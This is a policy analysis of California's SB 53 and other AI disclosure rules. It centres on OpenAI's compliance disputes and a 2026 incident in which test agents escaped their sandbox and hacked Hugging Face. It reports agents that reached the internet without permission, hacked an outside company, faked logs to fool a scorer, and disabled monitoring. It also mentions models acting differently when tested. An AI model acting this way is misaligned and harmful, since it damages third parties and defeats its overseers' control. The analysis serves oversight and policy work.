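A company may have good reasons for keeping two frameworks. Its own definitions of risk may be broader than the legal ones, and it may want to test new safeguards before making them binding. But a reader of the detailed voluntary policy may not realise that SB 53 requires the company to follow only the other framework.

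### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that, because of this rating, the framework required OpenAI, before using the model widely inside the company, to have safeguards against it deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The group alleged that OpenAI hadn't put those safeguards in place.

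OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

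OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) makes this defence less convincing. OpenAI concedes that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards apply regardless of the model's autonomy. It also says it lacks robust tests for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. So even on OpenAI's own reading, the exemption depended on an ability that the company couldn't measure well. In the same document, OpenAI gave the model a "High" cyber rating because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

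Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous. Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's own findings, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who both write about AI safety, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by changing the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. The case shows a weakness in making companies' own words binding, because a company that writes an unclear promise can later choose the meaning that suits it.

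The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents escaped from their test, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented these safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

### The complaint over GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

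The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, concerned OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework. The framework names four categories of risk (cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and describes three capability tiers for most of them. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The missing loss-of-control assessment drew the most attention because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

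OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document showed how its practices fit the legal requirements. OpenAI had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework and was open about Astra's cyber risk, which it gave the highest possible rating. But the Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment of loss of control.

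The complaint is stronger on some points than on others. A missing tier for manipulation is probably not a violation. OpenAI doesn't promise in its governance framework to publish a tier for every model. It writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and defines no tiers for it, and California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation.

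By contrast, OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control. If it made this assessment but left it out of the system cards, it may have broken SB 53's duty to summarise such assessments at release. If it never made the assessment, it may have broken its own framework. OpenAI's best defence would be that the system cards contain the relevant information under another name, which a court or the attorney general could check fairly easily.

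Neither complaint is known to have led to a fine or a public finding under SB 53. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company failed to follow its own policies, but the first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law.

The Midas Project has also criticised Google. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that Google at first said its assessment of the older model still applied, and later said it had done additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. The Midas Project suspects customers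 had already been using that model for a week, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### What outsiders can check

The Midas Project could find missing risk tiers because anyone can compare a system card with a framework, but those documents could not have shown whether OpenAI had actually run a test it reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

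The documents that might settle many questions are confidential. Outsiders can't read the internal-use summaries that developers send to California, so they can't tell whether a company sent a thorough one, a thin one or none. They also can't count the incidents that companies don't disclose. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that a developer that hasn't disclosed any escaped models may still have had some. This makes comparisons unfair to companies that disclose more, because they can look more dangerous than companies that disclose nothing.

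Published test results are also weaker evidence when a model detects signs that it is being tested, because it may then behave better or perform worse than it would in real use. Even an honest and complete transparency report can therefore be wrong about the model.

Outside evaluators can learn more, but the company decides what they may examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, study the activity behind the Hugging Face attack. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. They could establish much of what the agents did, but not whether the company had been negligent.

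### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can fill some of these gaps if they feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

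The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A developer needs to protect some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model, and employees can break a reasonable rule while doing useful work. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access also depends on its staff to explain what the records mean. If staff expect to lose their jobs over an informal conversation, they will probably answer only the questions they are allowed to.

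SB 53 might not protect OpenAI employees who talk to METR, because its whistleblower rules don't cover reports to outside evaluators. The EU Code's ban on retaliation protects METR's staff, not these employees. A legislature that wants outside evaluation to work could protect employees who give information to an evaluator their company has approved, perhaps with an exception for secrets the evaluator doesn't need.

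## What the 2026 Hugging Face breach showed about incident reporting

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, but nobody had told them to attack another company. State officials later concluded that SB 53, which had been in force for half a year at the time of the breach, did not require OpenAI to report it.

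The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to California's account in Stanciuc (2026), *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

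### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios reports the June alert, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports the contact on 17 July.

- Late May: an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
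- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert about suspicious activity. On-call staff decide that the test can continue.
- 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and restarts its tests. The leaders handling it don't know about the message board.
- 10 to 13 July: agents find and use Hugging Face credentials, then break into its systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, announces it publicly.
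- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects them to the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its involvement.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI learned of the attack when Hugging Face told it. This matters legally because reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident.

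Anthropic and Meta announced in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Those incidents didn't trigger SB 53 either, according to Mission Local.

OpenAI was slower to disclose that its agents had taken over a German website in May. It acknowledged this only in September, a day after outside researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts they had found on the site, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It also promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. By 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

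### The four tests in SB 53

Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 has four definitions of a critical safety incident, and the breach clearly does not meet three of them.

One category of reportable incident covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury. The agents took code, credentials and data, but no published account describes them taking a frontier model's weights, and nobody was physically hurt.

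Another category of reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The breach was the right type of event, since California's list includes both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But nothing published about Hugging Face's losses suggests damage close to the law's threshold of $1 billion.

The loss-of-control test fails for a simpler reason. OpenAI lost control of its models, but the law also requires death or bodily injury.

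The remaining criterion, and the only one that doesn't require harm, is whether a model deceived its developer to undermine the developer's controls. It excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which would explain the state's answer.

That reading of the exclusion is open to doubt. OpenAI designed its evaluation to provoke hacking, and a test of whether a model can break into a practice target is not obviously a test of whether it will deceive OpenAI. The stronger argument against a duty to report is that the agents may not have been trying to undermine OpenAI's monitoring. They faked parts of their activity logs, but Forlini reports that they did so to fool the test's automated scorer.

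The emergency office's conclusion is therefore defensible but less obvious than it sounded at the hearing. Snow also stated that conclusion 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so the office may not have had all the facts.

A later disclosure comes closer to meeting the deception test. In October, OpenAI reported that its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would then have owed California a report within 15 days if the behaviour also showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Such reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI sent one.

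### The same breach under other rules

No official has published a ruling on how the other rules would apply to the breach. The answers here are interpretations of the rules' texts, and a regulator or court could disagree with them.

New York and Illinois define an incident in essentially the same way as California, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the breach even if their laws had been in force. New York's new office could use its power to write reporting rules to ask for more information, but it may not be able to change the legislature's definition of an incident. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could ask why safeguards described in a company's framework had failed.

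Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody is injured. OpenAI signed the Code, so it probably owed the AI Office a first report within five days of reasonably suspecting its models' involvement. If the five days ran from 20 July, the deadline was 25 July. But the main model behind the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such models. The case for a report is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, was also involved. The Commission couldn't have fined OpenAI for missing the deadline, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

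The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have required a report too. It defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example through a model acting autonomously without a user's request or through a critical failure of technical controls. The breach fit both descriptions. OpenAI could still have argued that an attack on one company didn't demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but that argument would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own description of the incident as a "warning shot" for the world.

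Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true of incident reporting, because SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of frontier models and developers, but not of critical safety incidents.

| Rules | Status in July 2026 | Was a report required? | Deadline for any required report, counting from 20 July | Basis for the answer |
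|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No | 4 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Probably not | 23 July | Interpretation of the text |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in force | Probably not | 23 July | Interpretation of the text |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, and signed by OpenAI | Probably | 25 July | Interpretation of the text |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Probably | 23 July | Interpretation of the text, supported by Wiener |

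OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. A duty to report the attack itself would therefore have given officials more detail, but probably not an earlier warning. Such a duty matters more when the victim doesn't notice the attack or doesn't disclose it. KQED notes that California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but has no similar public disclosure rule for the developer whose model did the hacking.

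### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at its offices and took no payment, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concentrated on the last seven days of the 18-day period they examined, which ended on 13 July.

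The three researchers agreed to leave out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. They also didn't check OpenAI's technical report, which they hadn't seen before publication. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their findings except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

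These limits leave open the question of when OpenAI should have recognised the problem. The May observations and the 19 July alert fell outside the period covered. The June alert and the 5 July security incident fell within it, but the limits excluded any assessment of how well OpenAI responded. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's awareness of the problem therefore comes from OpenAI.

The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. A company that volunteers for an investigation has a reason to exclude the most embarrassing questions, but a law could give investigators access to the whole period and let them judge the company's response.

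### California's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation after the breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Axios reported that Alabama had sent its own subpoena in August, and Pennsylvania joined a coalition of states demanding information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released", although OpenAI was testing it internally. A standard incident report could prevent such confusion.

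California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoena with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It sued on 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports two legal grounds:

- Under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, California alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety.
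- Under public nuisance law, it alleges that these practices endangered the public.

Neither claim depends on the breach meeting SB 53's definition of an incident. Lecher (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that Bonta argues the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May and June support that argument, but a court will have to decide what OpenAI's staff understood at the time and whether its precautions were reasonable.

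OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. If other developers took similar risks, that may help OpenAI argue that its testing was reasonable by industry standards, but it does little to answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about those risks.

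The state is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people lost, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000, a fifth of the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. But the order to change its practices could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

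The public could also learn little from the reporting system. California officials obtained the figure of 80 incidents after opening an investigation, and the public learned it from a lawsuit. Even then, Bonta complained that OpenAI had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

### Proposals to widen the definition

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. The legislature was in the last days of its session, and no amendment is known to have passed.

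The monitoring proposal may be the most useful part, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. California's 15-day reporting period starts only on discovery, so poor monitoring delays the deadline. New York and Illinois avoid some of the delay by starting the period when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but the company still has to notice signs of the incident first.

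OpenAI's proposed definition of an incident is less satisfactory. It covers behaviour that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That includes the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the posts on the German website, because there is no sign that the agents obtained confidential information there. It also excludes the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI isn't an outside organisation. OpenAI used a broader test for its notices to outsiders. That test included possible disruption to an online service, even if no confidential information was exposed. A legislature could reasonably start from that test.

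Even under the broader test, developers would usually have to report only after a model had affected someone else. Officials would have received a warning before the attack on Hugging Face only if California had required a report when agents first reached the internet without permission in May, or at the latest after the alert in June. An earlier report might have done little good, because SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a developer from testing a model. But if the state had passed on a general warning, other developers could have checked for similar escapes.

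The objection to a wider reporting rule is that minor incidents would make serious ones harder to notice. California's emergency office told Mission Local that legislators didn't mean SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Models often cheat on tests or misuse a tool, and an office would learn very little from a report each time.

The available counts suggest that a government could handle the reports required by a carefully drafted rule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents at four developers in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control and 100 notices to outsiders. These counts use different definitions and cover different periods, so they aren't a reliable forecast. But if five developers each reported 100 incidents a year, the state would get about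 ten reports a week, which a small team could read. The number could rise quickly as companies run more agents and get better at monitoring them.

Smaller developers would bear part of the cost. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argues in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that OpenAI's proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI itself told Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often couldn't. California could address this by requiring continuous monitoring only from large frontier developers, while still requiring all developers to report known incidents.

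A workable rule would separate urgent reports from routine ones. Developers could report within 72 hours when a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, obtained forbidden internet access or disabled its monitoring. They could include less serious cases in the confidential summaries that large developers already send to California. The exclusion for evaluations would still protect a company that deliberately provoked bad behaviour inside a test, because companies might otherwise avoid tests that reveal dangerous behaviour for fear of having to report the results. The exclusion would end once the model got outside the test.

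## Does compulsory disclosure change what companies do?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, so it is too early to measure whether they make AI companies behave more safely. The best evidence comes from older disclosure rules in other industries, where researchers could compare organisations that had to publish information with similar ones that didn't. Those rules seem to have made mines and tap water safer. They probably did less for restaurant customers than people long believed, and they left some heart patients worse off.

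### Why publicity might work

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil set out the standard theory in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. In this theory, disclosure changes what an organisation does only if people come across the information while making a decision, understand it and choose differently because of it. The organisation must then notice and care enough to improve. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) describes the hygiene grade in a restaurant window as Fung, Graham and Weil's model case. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat, and an owner who loses customers because of a poor grade has a reason to improve hygiene.

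The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure usually fails, and have called it a "spectacular failure". They argue that people face far more disclosures than they could read, often don't want to study their decisions, and lack the background to use what they do read. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures anyway, because they seem inexpensive and offend few people.

This argument is mainly about ordinary consumers who are given mortgage papers or medical consent forms. It applies less well to AI safety frameworks, which could work with a few dozen expert readers if those readers had some power over the company.

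### Mines

In 2010, after a disaster killed 29 miners in West Virginia, Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. A government website had published the same records since 2000, so the law drew more attention to them without adding new information.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with mines whose owners weren't. Safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the registered owners' mines, relative to the others. Labour productivity also fell, costing coal mines about 0.9% of revenue. The lost productivity suggests that owners changed how they ran the mines,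 not just how they kept records.

Investors were probably part of the reason. When an owner had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%. Mutual funds also cut their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment.

Public anger over the disaster could have put more pressure on SEC-registered owners than on others. To check, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups responded to it alike, which makes the result fairly convincing. But the mine owners were disclosing citations written by government inspectors, whereas AI developers mostly publish their own assessments.

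### Drinking water

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations of federal limits. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones only had to make it available. Mailing reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. These suppliers had averaged only one violation every two years, so mailing prevented roughly one violation per supplier every five to seven years.

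In a national follow-up, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) found a similar effect. They matched suppliers subject to different disclosure requirements and estimated that violations fell by about 33%. The improvement lasted at least four years, and it made little reliable difference whether a supplier mailed the report or just published it in a newspaper. One weakness is that every supplier had to write a report, so no comparison group was fully exempt from the law.

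It is less clear why it worked, because customers can't easily switch to another water company. In an earlier commentary, Bennear and Olmstead thought that suppliers feared a political reaction. They doubted that suppliers learned anything from the reports, since suppliers already had to measure violations and report them to the state. But in the national data, suppliers responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income or politics, so Baker and colleagues concluded that preparing the reports had probably prompted suppliers to improve their processes.

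If that is right, a disclosure rule can work even when hardly anyone reads the documents, which is encouraging for AI. But Baker and colleagues couldn't test this explanation directly or rule out that some suppliers had sampled their water in ways meant to avoid detecting violations, a practice earlier research had observed. The suppliers were also reporting violations of about 90 legal limits on contaminants, while SB 53 sets no safety limits that a developer could report breaking.

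### Restaurants

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in January 1998. Five years later, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 other places then adopted grades. According to Ho and colleagues, officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates over whether to adopt them.

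Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found a different explanation. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that hadn't introduced grades, they found the same apparent effect. The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected the statistical model.

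Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that the fall was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved restaurants nearby. That is possible, but the outbreak is the simpler explanation, and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of such spillovers when they tested for them.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other findings, that inspection scores rose and that customers paid attention to the grades. Later work supports the finding about customers. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%. Grades may well have made kitchens cleaner, but the evidence that they kept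 people out of hospital is weak.

### Heart surgery

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates from heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how sick patients were. But surgeons know things about their patients that no adjustment accounts for, so a surgeon could improve a rating by turning away the riskiest cases.

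*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart-attack patients in these two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. The sample included patients who never had surgery, so the results cover those whom surgeons turned away. The share of patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%. Average hospital spending rose by about 4%.

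The report cards' one clear benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Results seemed to improve when they looked only at patients who had surgery, as earlier studies had done, so the published numbers could improve while patients as a whole did worse.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

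Supporters of disclosure have long cited the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal programme created in 1986 that makes American factories report how much of certain chemicals they release. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, says reported releases fell by 44% after the programme began. The dispute is over how much of that fall was real and how much the programme caused.

Some of the reported decline probably came from the reporting rules, since plants that use less than a set amount of a chemical don't have to report it. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts may have come from plants that no longer had to report. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors, which didn't always show the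 large drops that companies reported.

Oil refineries became cleaner after the US began requiring them to report toxic emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory, but largely as a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005). If the inventory helped, it was most likely because state and local governments used the data.

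Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018), however, found that house prices near newly listed plants fell when the government added more industries to the inventory in 2000. This shows that at least some home buyers responded to the information, but not that the plants changed what they did.

A newer rule on greenhouse gases allows a cleaner comparison because it covers only plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year. Yang, Muller and Liang found in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* that covered power plants cut their emission rates by 7%. But companies that also owned plants below the threshold increased emission rates there, as the think tank Niskanen Center notes in its summary of the study.

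*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes that environmental disclosure rules mostly fail, and that those backed by legal consequences are the most promising. The first claim looks too broad given the results on water and greenhouse gases. The second is more persuasive, because the mine and water rules, which have some of the best supporting evidence, both publicised violations of binding standards.

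### Who could act on an AI company's documents

These results apply to frontier AI only by analogy, and a frontier developer differs from a mine or a water company in ways that could make the comparison wrong. Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions at least suggest what to look for, including whether the people who read the disclosures can affect the company.

| Reader | What they could do | What limits them |
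|---|---|---|
| Investors | Sell shares or put pressure on the board | Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people |
| Insurers | Raise premiums, refuse cover or require safeguards | They have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate losses |
| Business customers | Choose another model or negotiate safeguards | They may care more about price and reliability than about public risk |
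| Courts | Penalise false statements and broken promises | Someone has to sue, and vague promises are hard to enforce |
| Journalists and watchdog groups | Compare documents and publicise failures | They can't see the confidential records |
| Regulators | Ask questions and, in the EU, restrict a model | The state offices in the US can't stop a release |

Investors made a difference in mining, where a citation could lead to a fine or a mine closure. They have less reason to react to a weak AI safety framework because the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. They might react more to the prospect of large lawsuits or a forced withdrawal from Europe. The mine study also suggests an inexpensive reform, requiring listed developers to disclose safety incidents and breaches of their frameworks in their financial reports, which investors already read.

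Watchdog groups can make difficult documents usable, but they may not keep doing it. The Environmental Defense Fund once ran a website that turned the toxics data into simple information about local pollution. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reports that the Fund and most other groups working on the inventory have since dropped such efforts. The Midas Project does similar work on AI safety frameworks, and SB 53 does nothing to ensure that this work continues.

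Disclosure seems most likely to change what companies do when courts and regulators use it. They can demand records that the public never sees, and they are harder to ignore than a critical article. This fits the refinery evidence, in which governments were the most likely users of the data. The effect of SB 53 will therefore depend heavily on whether California's attorney general enforces it.

Some readers also need the information quickly. A study reported in Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions* found that households bought bottled water after a violation only if they heard about it immediately. A bank that uses an AI model could limit the model's access to its systems if it learned of a serious flaw the same day. California's public summary of incidents would not help the bank, because it comes out only once a year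 and omits names.

### Whether companies would respond

Disclosure might lead a developer to improve even without outside pressure, as it apparently did with water suppliers. For example, collecting every risk assessment for a quarterly summary could show senior managers that nobody had tested a model already in wide use inside the company. This effect is probably smaller at the leading developers, which wrote frameworks and system cards before any law required them, and could be larger at a company that had never written any.

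The heart-surgery results suggest that a developer required to publish summaries of its risk assessments could avoid the tests most likely to produce alarming results, much as some surgeons avoided the sickest patients. SB 53 makes this fairly easy because it lets each company choose its tests. It would be harder if outside evaluators chose them.

Companies could also move risky activity to where they have to disclose less, as the power companies did. A developer might keep its most capable model for internal use, for which California requires only a confidential summary, or train a model with just under 10^26 operations. Developers would probably make less money from a weaker or unreleased model, which should discourage both practices, but researchers should still watch for them.

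### Comparable results

Nobody can rank AI developers from their safety frameworks the way a diner with no knowledge of bacteria can rank restaurants from their hygiene grades, because each company defines its own capability levels and runs its own tests.

A common grade would be easier to use, but it would be useful only if the graders were consistent. The Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation among San Diego's restaurant inspectors and inconsistent scoring in New York, and AI evaluators have much less experience than restaurant inspectors. Companies could also try to game a single grade. For now, it would be more useful for several outside groups to run the same tests on every leading model and publish each result separately.

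### Harm too rare to count

No AI model has yet caused a disaster of the kind SB 53 defines as a catastrophic risk, so researchers can't check whether the law makes such disasters less common. Even foodborne illness was too erratic to measure well. Jin and Leslie counted 910 hospital admissions in California in 1999, about 1.3 a month in each of the areas they compared. Ho and colleagues found that a few outbreaks accounted for most admissions, and that better study designs couldn't reliably detect even a substantial effect.

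A study of AI disclosure would therefore have to measure something that happens more often than catastrophes and plausibly leads to them, such as successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The toxics dispute is a reason not to use companies' own figures. Incident counts would also mislead, because better monitoring finds more incidents.

### A study that could settle the question

A study of SB 53's effect could compare large frontier developers, which have the full duties under the law, with developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, before and after January 2026. It would have few companies to compare. If five developers had the full duties and two didn't, there would be only 21 possible pairs of companies, so even if the two smaller developers improved least, that result would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The study would also have to separate the law's effect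 from the effects of the Hugging Face breach, the federal reviews and the EU's new enforcement powers, all of which came in the same year.

Comparing states won't show much about whether disclosure laws change what companies do, because a developer sells the same model everywhere, whereas a restaurant or hospital is in one place. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for the same kinds of incident. Officials could run a narrower test by checking whether companies start to report sooner to California as well, though this would measure promptness rather than safety.

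A better comparison is between older and newer models from the same company in the EU. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, while newer ones had to comply much earlier. If companies strengthened the safeguards on their older models only as the 2027 deadline approached, the law would be the most likely cause. Outside testers could check this by running the same attacks on the older models every few months, as long as companies kept those models available.

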